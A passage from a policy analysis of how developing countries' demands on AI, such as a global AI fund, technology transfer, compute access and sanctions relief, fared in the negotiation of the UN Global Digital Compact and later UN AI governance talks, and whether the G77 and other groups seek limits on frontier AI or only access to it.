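Singapore, speaking for 55 small states, wanted to keep the AI section open until the High-level Advisory Body had finished its report. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) wanted the Compact to take account of AI's effect on jobs. The Democratic Republic of Congo, on behalf of the group of French-speaking ambassadors, pressed for AI systems trained in more languages. It also proposed a global fund against digital illiteracy, with voluntary contributions from states, companies and philanthropists. The group includes France and Canada, so these proposals did not come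 from developing countries alone.

### Five demands from the zero draft to adoption

The table compares the versions on the fund, technology transfer, compute and data, coercive measures, and the UN's role. The revision 3 entries are based on the leaked copy, and the revision 4 entries are based on Surasky.

| Version | Global fund for AI | Technology transfer | Compute and data | Unilateral coercive measures | UN role in AI governance |
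|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April 2024 | Fund with a target of $100 million at launch in 2025, from voluntary contributions | "voluntary transfer" on "mutually agreed terms" once; two mentions without conditions | Fund to support compute for running existing models on local data; South-South cooperation on compute and data | Not mentioned | "central role" in supporting it |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Fund with an "initial amount" of $100 million | "voluntary" gone; "mutually agreed terms" three times | "compute capacity" as a subject for North-South cooperation too | Not mentioned | "vital role" in supporting and facilitating it |
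| Revision 2, 26 June | Fund without a sum; progress report within 12 months | As in revision 1 | Help with "AI talent, data and compute capacities"; "affordable compute resources" | Not mentioned | "critical role" in enabling and supporting it |
| Revision 3, 11 July | No fund; Secretary-General invited to develop "innovative financing options" | "mutually agreed terms" four times | Help with "AI capacities"; "affordable compute resources" stays | Not mentioned | "important role" in shaping, enabling and supporting it |
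| Revision 4, late August | Secretary-General requested to develop voluntary options, with a proposed Global Fund on AI in mind | No change reported | No change reported | Not mentioned; objectors ask for a ban | No change reported; Panel and Dialogue stay |
| Adopted text, 22 September | "innovative voluntary financing options" | As in revision 3 | "affordable compute resources" | Absent from the principles and the chapter on the digital economy | As in revision 3 |

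#### The fund

The zero draft called the fund the Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development and specified a sum and a launch year. The Secretary-General was to run the fund, which would pay for data sets, compute, skills training and AI projects that served the UN's development goals. Romania's ambassador said on 5 April that the idea came from the High-level Advisory Body. According to Digital Watch's summary of the meeting, delegations were interested but wanted to know what the fund would add and what it would cost.

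After the first round of comments, the draft still included the $100 million for the fund, but called it an "initial amount" instead of a "target". Revision 2 dropped the figure in June. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* lists this among the main changes and describes the wording on the fund as lighter. Revision 2 still included a request to the Secretary-General to set up the fund, talk to donors and report on progress within a year.

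In July the co-facilitators replaced the fund with an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop financing options. Revision 3 also encouraged investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", where revision 2 had encouraged "public and private investment".

The drafts do not show who asked for these cuts. The United States is a plausible candidate because it had warned about duplication, and other donors may well have agreed. No public statement shows the G77 defending the fund by name, and the group's own doubts about new bodies would have made the fund easier to drop.

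According to Surasky, Revision 4 changed the invitation to the Secretary-General into a request, which is firmer, and asked him to take into account the Advisory Body's recommendation of a Global Fund on AI. But it also weakened the paragraph by making the financing explicitly "voluntary" and dropping the special mention of developing countries.

#### Technology transfer

In revision 1, the co-facilitators removed the word "voluntary", as the G77 had asked in April. But they also added "on mutually agreed terms" to two passages on technology transfer that had carried no condition, which left the G77 hardly better off. This raised the number of conditional mentions of technology transfer from one to three, and revision 3 added a fourth.

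Technology owners lost nothing when "voluntary" was removed, because the United States already read "mutually agreed terms" as voluntary. The Group had asked for preferential access and favourable terms in its speeches, but neither appears in any draft from April to July.

The fourth mention came with something the G77 did want. In April it had asked for means of implementation to be addressed throughout the Compact. Revision 2 included a sentence saying that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable" means. Revision 3 replaced that sentence with a new principle, under which states "will enhance partnerships to ensure the provision of the required means of implementation". The principle is in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* as adopted. It gives the subject more prominence, but the word "predictable" would have been more useful to a finance ministry.

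#### Compute and data

Compute is the one subject on which the co-facilitators were ahead of the G77. The fund in the zero draft was to support capacity "that can apply existing AI models to localized data sets", meaning capacity to run and adapt models that others had trained. Outside the fund, the draft treated compute as a matter for South-South and triangular cooperation (usually two developing countries with a richer partner). Revision 1 added North-South cooperation, which at least brought in the countries that have most of the hardware.

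Revision 2 was the most favourable draft for developing countries. It promised international cooperation to help them build "AI talent, data and compute capacities", supported partnerships to increase access to open models, open training data and compute, and pledged to promote "affordable compute resources". Revision 3 shortened the first phrase to "AI capacities", but the other two commitments stayed and are in the adopted AI section. The Compact therefore deals with compute more fully than either 2024 resolution, though it doesn't define "affordable".

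The drafts became vaguer on data. Revisions 1 and 2 included a statement that uncoordinated regulation had contributed to "asymmetric concentrations of data and capacities to use it", but Revision 3 omitted it. In June, support for open data initiatives replaced the zero draft's plan for shared pools of data, or "data commons".

The adopted Compact keeps open AI models on its list of digital public goods but adds a condition. Revision 3 described these goods as things that anyone could freely use and adapt. The final version describes them as goods that comply with applicable law, standards and best practices "and do no harm". A government could cite that clause to try to stop the release of a dangerous open model, and a developing country could cite the rest of the paragraph to defend open release.

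#### Unilateral coercive measures

In February and April, the G77 asked for language on sanctions, and China supported it. The co-facilitators left it out of every version that governments considered between April and August. It is also absent from the adopted principles, where China had wanted it.

Softer phrases replaced it. Revision 1 gained a commitment to "an open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory digital environment for all", close to words that the G77 and China had both used on 5 April. In revision 2, the co-facilitators added that this environment should enable small and medium-sized enterprises to compete. The addition made it a commitment about market access for small firms, which was less useful to a state that wanted to complain about export controls.

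Revision 3 also added a commitment to "maintain stable and resilient supply chains" for digital products, which survived into the final text. China could quote it against American restrictions on chips, and the United States could quote it in favour of moving production away from China, which is perhaps why both accepted it.

#### A UN seat

The G77 wanted a "leading role" for the UN. Successive drafts weakened this to "central", then "vital", then "critical" and, from July onwards, "important". However, revision 3 did give the UN a part in "shaping" AI governance as well as supporting it.

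The changes to who could take part in the new forum mattered more. The zero draft proposed an annual dialogue of experts from civil society, academia, companies and "government AI safety institutes or other equivalent offices". Hardly any developing country had a safety institute in April 2024. Revision 1 replaced the dialogue with a "contact group" of government experts responsible for AI safety and governance, which again favoured states that had such officials. Revision 2 restored the dialogue and gave every member state the right to take part.

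As the dialogue became more inclusive, the safety provisions weakened. The zero draft tasked the dialogue with promoting AI safety standards, including those developed through the international AI safety summits. The scientific panel was to report every six months and "as necessary, provide early warning". By revision 2, the early warning was gone and the reports were annual. By revision 3, the reports had no schedule, and a general commitment to compatible safety standards and risk management had become a commitment to share best practices.

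It is unclear who wanted these changes. Developing countries may not have sought them, since the United States and others were wary of any UN body that might try to regulate AI. But the changes matter for limits on frontier AI, because the only AI forum in which all developing countries have a seat began without most of the safety tasks first proposed for it.

### July: both sides reject revision 3

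The co-facilitators put revision 3 under the silence procedure on 12 July 2024, with a deadline of 3 p.m. on 16 July. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, reports that the G77, the European Union, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia were among those that broke silence. In Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), a group of civil society organisations also said they understood that states had broken silence, and complained that nobody had published the draft.

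Each party's objections are less certain. Surasky says he learned indirectly that three parts of the draft were disputed, those on internet governance, AI governance and the follow-up to the Compact, but he doesn't say which governments objected to each. His post is also not fully reliable, since it swaps the sponsors of the two 2024 AI resolutions.

The positions from April suggest that each side objected to what it had failed to get, though this is an inference. The United States had wanted follow-up to run through existing UN processes, but revision 3 kept a plan for a new coordinating office in the UN secretariat and a high-level review meeting. The G77 had lost the fund and the "predictable" means of implementation, and the UN's role had been reduced to an important one. The G77's members may not have agreed on their reasons for objecting, since Surasky reports clashes within the group.

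On 22 August the co-facilitators held an online consultation with non-governmental groups. They then circulated revision 4.

### August: a few governments reject revision 4

Surasky dates the start of the second silence procedure to 27 August. An unofficial copy of the draft was circulating publicly a day later, according to the DNS Research Federation, a non-profit that studies internet governance. The silence was broken again on 29 August, this time by individual states.

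The accounts differ on which states blocked the draft, but both name India, Iran and Russia. Surasky adds Syria, Venezuela and Nicaragua. *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), from DENIC, the registry for Germany's internet domain, adds Eritrea and implies that there were others. All the states named except Russia belong to the G77, so some members were now blocking a draft that neither account shows the group rejecting as a bloc.

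According to Surasky, the objectors wanted to add an explicit ban on unilateral coercive measures in digital cooperation, and previously agreed language on technology companies' respect for the laws of the countries where they operate. They also contested more than twenty paragraphs, on subjects including human rights, satellite orbits, the scientific panel and AI finance. DENIC explains the objections more narrowly, saying that the objectors mainly disliked the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns.

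The whole G77 had raised the subject of coercive measures in February and again in April, and three of the objectors were themselves under American sanctions. That is hard to reconcile with Surasky's view that the demand looked like a strategy to weaken the process rather than a genuine concern, though the objectors may also have enjoyed the disruption.

He also concluded from the disputed paragraphs that finance was not a significant obstacle to agreement, although one of them was about AI finance. The handful of governments prepared to hold up the Compact in the last weeks of talks were mainly concerned about sovereignty, sanctions and human rights, which a package of training and compute would not have addressed.

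### Adoption on 22 September

More than ten states formally objected to a draft ("broke silence") before the summit that adopted the Compact, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation (2024), a German political foundation. On the summit's opening day, Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact for the Future, with Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria as sponsors. It would have added a paragraph stressing that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

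The Republic of the Congo, on behalf of the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and 143 states voted in favour. The Assembly adopted the Pact itself without a vote, although the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, presents the 143 votes as support for the Pact. The episode is some of the best evidence from the negotiation of what most developing countries thought of the result. The G77 had broken silence in July and had not got the fund back, yet African governments led the move to stop a few states from reopening the text over sovereignty.

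### What the adopted AI section contains

In the Compact's section on AI, states commit to setting up the Scientific Panel, with balanced geographical representation, and to holding the Global Dialogue alongside existing UN meetings. Two more co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, were to negotiate the details, and those talks produced resolution 79/325.

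In the paragraph on funding, member states ask the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building that take account of the Advisory Body's proposal for a fund. The UN's online summary, *Global Digital Compact*, describes this as a promise to "consider options for a Global Fund on AI". That is a generous reading, because no one is obliged to choose any of the options.

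A more general paragraph on finance in the adopted text, as posted on the ITU's website, calls on governments to make digital support an integral part of development assistance. In the zero draft, the co-facilitators used similar language but also proposed "benchmarking" what donors spent. They dropped that word in May, which removed the possibility of comparing donors.

These provisions place no duties on frontier AI companies beyond the Compact's general appeals to respect human rights and be transparent. No clause restricts the training of AI systems or makes their release depend on a test.

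### Was it a poor bargain?

Some of the sharpest criticism came from organisations in the South. At the consultation on 22 August, IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, spoke for itself and the Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of civil society groups. IT for Change's *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024) lists five gaps, beginning with "silence on development financing stimulus", and describes the draft's approach to data governance as "status-quoist". The changes made to the finance paragraph after revision 3 probably would not have satisfied the Forum, because they made explicit that any money would be voluntary.

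The final text is stronger on market concentration in its principles than in its commitments. The G77's phrase "ending technological monopoly" never entered a draft. But revision 1 added a principle that inclusion in the digital economy "requires tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", and this survived every later round, although much else was cut. None of the ten commitments on the digital economy takes it up. The text mentions fair competition when describing a good legal framework and provides for small firms to have a chance to compete, but it commits nobody to break up, regulate or even study a dominant company.

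Critics can also point to the loss of numerical targets. The zero draft set goals that 80 percent of people should have basic digital skills and that an entry-level broadband subscription should cost less than 2 percent of the average income of the poorest 40 percent. Revision 3 replaced the first with "maximum coverage" and the second with a price "accessible to the widest section of the population". In April the G77 had praised the measurable commitments but asked why the co-facilitators had chosen some targets and not others, so it must have had some reservations about them.

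The counterargument is that the Panel and the Dialogue are harder to undo than a promise of money. A $100 million fund that depended on voluntary contributions might have opened in 2025 with very little in it. The two bodies needed only a further resolution to begin, not any donor's agreement, and the Assembly adopted one within a year. Developing countries can use each meeting of the Dialogue to raise again the demands they lost in 2024, as the G77 did on financing in Geneva.

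This seems the stronger case. Developing countries had asked for equal participation at least as consistently as for money, and in AI governance they got a version of it. But the forum they joined has no power over the companies or governments whose technology they want. They can regularly ask for access there, and the frontier AI states remain free to refuse.

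## Do developing countries all want the same things?

Developing countries agree that they want skills, money, a say in global rules on AI and the freedom to make their own rules. They differ over what they need most. Lesotho puts trained people and working institutions first. The African Union wants data and computing power under African control. Brazil, India and other large economies want room to build their own industries. The Gulf states need advanced chips, and states under sanctions want an end to restrictions.

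Uruguay's statement for the Group of 77 in Geneva in July 2026 is a convenient summary of the bloc's common position. It covers computing capacity, energy, data, research and talent, but not open-source models, local languages or sanctions, although members have asked for all three elsewhere. The omissions suggest that too few members insisted on these demands, or that members could not agree on them, but they don't mean that the Group opposes them.

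### The least developed countries

In Geneva, Lesotho's deputy prime minister endorsed the statements of the G77 and the African Group and set out four priorities (Government of Lesotho, *Country Statement of the Kingdom of Lesotho*, 2026). The first was capacity-building, on the grounds that a country without skills and institutions cannot regulate AI, adopt it safely or "negotiate global rules from an informed position". The second was openness, including open models, to reduce dependency and cost and allow local adaptation. The other two were digital systems for public services, such as digital identity and data exchange, and sector-by-sector regulation by existing regulators.

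The speech included a proposal for a framework to make fragmented public records usable, since many African countries have data but "lack data ready for AI". It included no request for chips or data centres. The framework would be cheap by the standards of AI policy, and a foreign donor could meet much of the need with staff and software.

Other requests from this group are even more basic. In January 2026 the Group of 77 described poor connectivity and a lack of skills as a fundamental challenge, particularly for the least developed countries. Bangladesh, another of these countries, had asked for affordable connectivity at the United Nations consultation of 29 February 2024. Most of the least developed countries are in Africa, and the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) notes that power cuts are common in most African countries and that generators and battery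 systems are often the main source of power.

Lesotho did not say what it would refuse. Its preference for existing regulators suggests that it would resist an agreement requiring it to set up and fund a new AI authority. Limits on training the most capable systems would have little direct effect on Lesotho, because it has no company that trains them. A ban on releasing capable open models would affect it more, because it would restrict something Lesotho ranks second among its priorities. Lesotho's views can't be assumed to represent those of more than forty countries, but others with small budgets have the same reasons to worry about having to fund a new authority and about a ban on open models.

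### The African Union

The African Union has gone further than the G77 in setting out what its members want. Foreign ministers adopted its AI strategy in Accra in July 2024. The strategy has five focus areas and fifteen action areas, from farming and health to safety standards, and much of it concerns what AI systems need to run, such as data centres. Africa had 1.8 percent of the world's large data centres in 2023, by the strategy's count, and existing centres met about a tenth of the continent's demand.

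The AU differs from the G77 on funding. It wants AI in Africa to be funded mainly by African governments and companies, so that the resulting capabilities are "sovereign". But it also asks foreign partners to support data sets, computing power and skills, and concedes that African private finance for AI is insignificant so far.

In Kigali on 4 April 2025, ministers and officials from 52 of Africa's 54 UN member states promised a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, according to AI Expo Africa's copy of the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This is 600 times the sum in the Compact's zero draft. The money would come from public, private and philanthropic sources, but the signatories did not say how much each would pay. They also promised "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" in every region of the continent and an "Africa-first" approach when governments buy AI.

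A year later, African ministers were still asking for the money. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), dated 16 April, they asked the AU's secretariat to speed up the creation of an African Fund for AI but mentioned no amount. They called for AI systems in African languages and for control over "the entire AI ecosystem". They also backed industrial policies that support data localisation (keeping data on domestic servers), technology transfer and the disclosure of source code.

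The request for source code is the most ambitious of these and goes well beyond transfer on mutually agreed terms. It is also hard to combine with limits on frontier AI, because a government trying to keep a dangerous system from people who might misuse it would not want its developer to hand over the code. A company would refuse for commercial reasons anyway.

African governments seem most likely to refuse arrangements that take their data and leave them as customers. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) expresses the same fear that developing countries will come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own national data. Free processing time in Virginia or Shenzhen would therefore meet only part of the demand. It might also be hard to use, since the AU strategy lists bandwidth and data sovereignty regulation among the difficulties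 African researchers face when using computers abroad.

### India, Brazil and the BRICS statement of 2025

BRICS is a group of eleven large emerging economies, including Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. All except Russia are on the G77's membership list. On 6 July 2025, BRICS leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro under Brazil's presidency adopted a statement on the global governance of AI. BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) reaffirms that the group works by consensus, so each member at least tolerated every line of the AI statement.

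The AI statement opens by calling for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance. The leaders then supported every country's right to set its own rules, develop its own research and pursue "technological autonomy". They asked for cooperation to widen access to AI technology and "critical components", a phrase that must include chips. They also asked for technical standards that do not keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market, and encouraged open-source development and smaller, specialised models that use fewer resources. Like the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, the statement excludes military AI.

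The leaders barely mentioned foreign aid. They wanted to remove barriers to finance for AI research, but they looked to "domestic measures" and the multilateral development banks to close gaps in capacity and infrastructure, and did not ask developed countries to pay. The G77, by contrast, wanted financing to become an "integral component" of AI governance. Its 2025 submission to a UN review of digital policy called for predictable, concessional funds and renewed commitments from developed countries, according to *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*, a summary by the civil society project CADE. Large economies can borrow or raise taxes for data centres, so aid matters less to them than being able to buy the equipment and choose their own regulations.

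Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the summit that AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries", as D'Auria reported in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* for the presidency's website. In the statement's only passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most tasks, the leaders also warned that a few actors might control it, which would widen inequality and create new forms of dependence. They called for a prudent approach, with ethical research and responsible deployment, and hoped AGI would speed up growth in developing countries. They did not mention the loss of human control over such a system.

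India's influence is easier to see in the passage on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which governments and companies can build services. India promoted the idea during its 2023 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies. The declaration from the G77's Havana summit that September mentioned neither digital public infrastructure nor AI. Digital Watch's *Havana declaration* says India's idea may have been left out because there was too little time between the G20 and G77 summits, or because China opposed it. If China did object, it had softened its position by 2025, when it accepted a favourable mention in the BRICS statement. By July 2026 the phrase was in the G77's common position too, and Lesotho was asking for much the same systems. This is the clearest case of one large member's project becoming a demand of the whole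 bloc.

India, one of the states that had objected to a draft of the Compact in 2024, chaired the next meeting of BRICS foreign ministers, in New York in September 2025 (SAnews, *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance*, 2025). The ministers again wanted AI governance to take place under the UN and to take account of national policies and sovereignty.

Joint texts are weaker evidence of what India and Brazil want than their own statements would be. In its national statement in February 2024, for instance, Brazil addressed gaps the G77 had left, asking that the Compact cover the environmental impact of digital technology and its effects on jobs. In its 2025 submission, the G77 was more worried that sustainability might become an obstacle to development. The BRICS leaders, meeting in Brazil, called environmental sustainability a prerequisite.

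Both countries would probably refuse an agreement that let American and Chinese companies keep their most capable systems but stopped anyone else from training an equivalent, because it would conflict with "technological autonomy". A very high limit that applied to everyone would be easier to accept, at least until an Indian or Brazilian company came near it.

### The Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have the money and energy that most of the G77 lacks. They are building large data centres with American chips, and the US government controls the export of those chips. A voluntary fund for training would do little for them, and they would be more likely to pay into it than to draw on it.

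Evidence of what they ask for in UN talks is indirect. According to ITU's *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (2025), the head of the UAE's telecommunications regulator and France's AI envoy co-chaired a meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2025. The role suggests that the UAE wants influence over the discussion, but chairs summarise other people's views, so the document doesn't show what the UAE itself asks for. The BRICS statement, which the UAE had accepted four days earlier, is slightly better evidence because it asks for access to critical components, as a country with capital, power and no advanced chip industry would.

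On the same reasoning, the Gulf states would probably oppose a ceiling on the size of data centres or tighter controls on where chips may go. Either could restrict what happens on their territory, even if the company training the model were American. Limits on frontier AI could therefore require concessions from countries that host data centres, and not only from the United States and China, as is usually assumed.

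### States under sanctions

Iran and Cuba want what other members want, but American sanctions block much of it. They want an end to restrictions more than they want a training programme or a fund. Iran helped delay the Compact in August 2024, partly over this demand.

A year later Iran accepted a BRICS statement without the term "unilateral coercive measures", and Cuba, as a partner country, endorsed it, according to D'Auria. The leaders called instead for efforts to avoid "barriers to global AI development and supply chains", a phrase vague enough to cover sanctions, export controls or tariffs. The G77 did not use the term "unilateral coercive measures" in Geneva in July 2026 either.

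Sanctioned states can evidently accept a declaration that omits their main demand. They would find it harder to accept an agreement that gave technology to their neighbours but not to them. No AI fund or development agency can meet their demand, because the United States would have to change its policies towards countries such as Iran or Cuba, which it adopted for reasons unrelated to AI.

### China

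China supports developing countries' requests but asks for little for itself. At the February 2024 consultation, it endorsed the G77's statement and called for technology transfer, infrastructure, finance and training for developing countries. It also offered its own Global AI Governance Initiative as a basis for future rules. These positions suggest that China wants to supply the technology and help write the terms.

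Limits on frontier AI would separate China's interests from those of most of the bloc, because a restriction on training would bind China but not Lesotho. Language about sovereignty, autonomy and open supply chains protects poor countries' freedom to set their own policies, but it also gives China, as a frontier AI state, arguments against outside limits and American chip controls.

The two interests are also in tension over market power. In its 2025 submission, the G77 called for action on the concentration of technological power among a few companies and countries. China is one of those countries, but it may be comfortable with the phrase because American companies are so far ahead in the consumer market. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an analysis by RAND, an American think-tank, which found that American language models received about 93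 percent of visits to the main platforms in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6 percent. These figures probably understate China's reach, because they don't count people who download open Chinese models and run them elsewhere.

Because the G77 needs China's assent, it is a poor channel for negotiating limits on frontier AI, though it is the obvious one for negotiating access. The African Group and the least developed countries don't have this problem, because China belongs to neither group.

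### Civil society in developing countries

Activists have been much blunter than governments about Chinese companies. Before the Geneva meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance issued a joint statement accusing "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" of dominating AI. The statement, published in full by a member organisation, CIPESA (2026), put those companies' share of the world's AI data centre capacity at over 90 percent. The two networks have 45 and 26 member organisations, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). Neither the G77 nor BRICS has named the two countries together in this way in the statements discussed here, and they could hardly do so with China taking part.

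The networks made five demands:

- an end to "AI extractivism", with a precautionary approach to new systems and minimum standards for work and the environment;
- "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle in climate agreements that all states share a problem but those with more responsibility and means do more about it;
- a moratorium on the sale and use of AI that poses a high risk to human rights, and a binding treaty on transnational corporations;
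- rules on cross-border data that respect each country's development needs and the rights of communities over their data;
- a global facility for public compute, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states fund together.

The last demand addresses a problem that governments mostly leave out when they praise open source. As the networks pointed out, even an open model often has to run on a private company's machines. A country that can download a model for free may still have to pay an American or Chinese cloud provider to use it.

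The proposed moratorium covers remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. It is the only outright prohibition in any of these documents, but it applies to particular uses and would not stop a company from training a more capable general system. Some G77 governments buy or operate such surveillance tools, which may be one reason the demand has come only from civil society. Many G77 governments have, however, voted at the UN for talks on autonomous weapons. The networks applied the principle of differentiated responsibilities mainly to funding, calling for global commitments to pay for locally led infrastructure and models in the South. They did not ask the countries with the most capable AI to accept tighter limits on it, though the principle would allow that.

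### Which demands unite the bloc?

Developing countries agree about data only in general terms. Almost all object to supplying data that others profit from. Colombia told the February 2024 consultation that developing countries provide vast amounts of data but lack the infrastructure to store and benefit from it. But they have proposed different remedies. Bangladesh wanted companies to compensate individuals, the AU's ministers backed storing data at home, and BRICS leaders wanted developing countries to have fair access to good data within privacy and security laws. A rule that kept all data at home would make the BRICS aim harder to achieve. Even African governments have supported both approaches, since the Kigali signatories promised frameworks for moving data across borders.

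The table compares the main demands with the G77's statement of July 2026.

| Demand | Who presses it | In the G77's July 2026 statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and institutions | All groups; Lesotho's first priority | Yes, as the first of four areas for action |
| A say in global rules, through the UN | All groups | Yes |
| Freedom to set national rules | All groups; most prominent in the BRICS statement | Yes, as sovereignty and "policy space" |
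| Outside finance | The G77 as a bloc; the AU as a supplement to African money | Yes, but voluntary |
| Connectivity and electricity | Mainly the least developed countries and the AU | Yes, as gaps to close |
| Computing power | The AU wants it on African soil; BRICS wants access to components | Yes, as a gap, with no supplier named |
| Digital public infrastructure | India, BRICS, Lesotho in substance | Yes, as a gap |
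| Open models | Lesotho, BRICS, the Kigali signatories | No |
| AI in local languages | The AU, Brazil for the Portuguese-speaking countries | No |
| Data localisation and source code | AU ministers | No |
| An end to sanctions | Iran, Cuba and other targeted states; the whole G77 in 2024 | No |

The demands that unite the bloc are mostly the ones that are easier to grant. Nobody would object to a package of training, seats in UN bodies and respect for national rules, but it would give India, Brazil or the UAE very little that they lack. After the United States and China, these states' consent matters most to frontier limits, because a company facing limits at home could look to them for chips, power and engineers. Lesotho has the same vote as India in the General Assembly, but developers are unlikely to move large training runs to Lesotho.

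A single package that satisfied every developing country would have to include regional data centres, chip exports, open models and relief from sanctions. Open models and freer chip exports would make limits on frontier AI harder to enforce. Separate offers would fit the evidence better. For example, the poorest countries could get connectivity, skills and public computing, and those with large data centres could get secure access to chips under agreed conditions. But the G77 exists to stop richer states from dealing with its members one at a time, and it would have good reason to see separate offers as an attempt to do that.

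## Have developing countries asked for limits on advanced AI, or only for access to it?

Developing countries have asked mostly for access. They also want safeguards against bias, surveillance and other harms, and in May 2026 the G77 said that voluntary measures would not be enough. But in five statements between August 2025 and July 2026, the G77 did not ask for limits on how capable AI systems may become or who may train them. A few members have called for international rules in general terms, and Bahrain is exploring a treaty.

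### Resolution 79/325 and the positions taken on it

Resolution 79/325 lists seven themes for the Global Dialogue. The United Nations later put them on a consultation form:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- capacity-building;
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governance;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
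- open-source software, open data and open models.

A government could propose frontier limits under safe AI or human oversight, but the resolution does not ask anyone to do so.

When the Assembly adopted the text in August 2025, Iraq, speaking for the G77, said AI's benefits depended on a fair and inclusive international governance framework. According to the United Nations press summary, Iraq wanted the framework to ensure equitable access, stop divides from widening and take account of AI's effects on society, but did not mention restraining developers.

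Denmark, speaking for the European Union, valued the Panel's scientific independence and the part that companies, researchers and civil society would play in the Dialogue. The G77 put more emphasis on governments, asking in January 2026 for a "strong intergovernmental foundation" so that states' priorities would be central to the results. A forum that governments control suits a bloc with more than two thirds of the Assembly's votes. It would also suit a negotiation on frontier limits, because only governments can bind the companies under their jurisdiction.

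### What the G77 has said since then

At the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, the Group of 77 asked for affordable financing, technology transfer and fair access to data. It hoped the Panel's advice would help developing countries to achieve "technological autonomy" and manage risks. In January it added that talks on AI governance must come with adequate financing, capacity-building and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries". It also wanted international frameworks that would let developing countries build and scale their own AI capabilities. A limit on training that kept today's leaders ahead would be hard to reconcile with these requests.

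The Group of 77 made its longest list of requests on 8 May 2026, at a preparatory meeting in New York. It asked for access to computing resources, data and foundational models (large general-purpose models that others can build on). It also asked for technology transfer "on fair and equitable terms" and said that developing countries must not remain "mere consumers" of AI.

In Geneva in July, the Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and named four areas for action:

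- make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation;
- put the Secretary-General's voluntary financing options into practice;
- use the Dialogue to arrange partnerships and technical help as well as to exchange views;
- get the Panel, the Dialogue and UN agencies to work together, so that scientific evidence leads to practical support.

All four are about delivering help. The Group also said it would judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships. A Dialogue that made the most capable systems safer but delivered no such access would fail that test.

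In May the Group also asked for multilingual AI systems and open technological ecosystems, and criticised restrictions on technology. It left these points out in July, perhaps only because speaking time was short.

### The sentences that bear on limits

#### "Voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks"

This sentence from the May statement is the closest the G77 has come to asking for binding rules on AI. European Union law uses "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, so a supporter of frontier limits might assume the G77 meant those models too.

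The context makes that unlikely. The sentence is in a paragraph on ethics, shortly after complaints about algorithmic bias, lack of transparency and the use of AI for surveillance and manipulation. In the next sentence, the Group called for safeguards against discrimination, bias, exclusion "and other potential harms". It did not mention loss of human control, biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, the usual reasons for proposing frontier limits.

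In that sentence, the Group does take the view that promises by companies will not be enough, but it doesn't specify what should supplement them. Either national laws against biased hiring software or a treaty would be consistent with the wording. In the same paragraph, the Group refers to "a risk analysis by countries" based on principles from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, which suggests that it was thinking mainly of national action.

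Even so, the position conflicts with American policy. On the final afternoon in Geneva, the US representative called voluntary cooperation between government and industry the only approach to AI security agile enough to work, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. In July, the G77 did not repeat its criticism of voluntary approaches.

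#### Measures that restrict technology flows

Also in May, the Group said that measures restricting technology flows, or placing undue constraints on access to knowledge, innovation and financing, could widen the AI divide and "must be carefully examined". This is milder than the Group's 2024 demands on unilateral coercive measures, because a government could examine its restrictions and still keep them.

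However, the wording is broad enough to cover safety rules that restrict technology flows, as well as export controls on chips, the most obvious target. A ban on releasing the most capable open models would restrict those flows directly, as would a rule allowing chips to go only to inspected data centres. A ceiling on the size of training runs in the United States and China would not, at least at first, because everyone who can use existing systems now could continue to do so. This suggests that the G77 would more readily accept a general limit on building AI systems than restrictions on who can have them.

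The Group used its strongest language about process, saying that any approach that bypasses multilateral forums or excludes most of the world's population is "neither sustainable nor acceptable". This position commits it to oppose a deal among a few powers that others are then expected to follow, even if the terms are sensible. It doesn't mean the Group would accept limits negotiated at the UN.

#### Principles with concrete support

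In July the Group called transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards against bias "essential". It added that such principles must come with concrete support "to ensure that all countries can implement them".

That is the closest any of the five statements comes to an offer. The Group had already accepted the principles without conditions, so this was not an exchange of acceptance for support, though a supporter of a trade might read it that way. The Group tied the support to putting the principles into practice, which for most members means setting up a regulator and training people to run it.

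Limits on frontier AI would require less of this from developing countries, since few have companies that the limits would apply to. They might need to report large data centres or check who is using them. They could then cite the Group's sentence as a good argument for help with the cost, though it includes no offer to support the limits in return.

### What the Scientific Panel found about concentration

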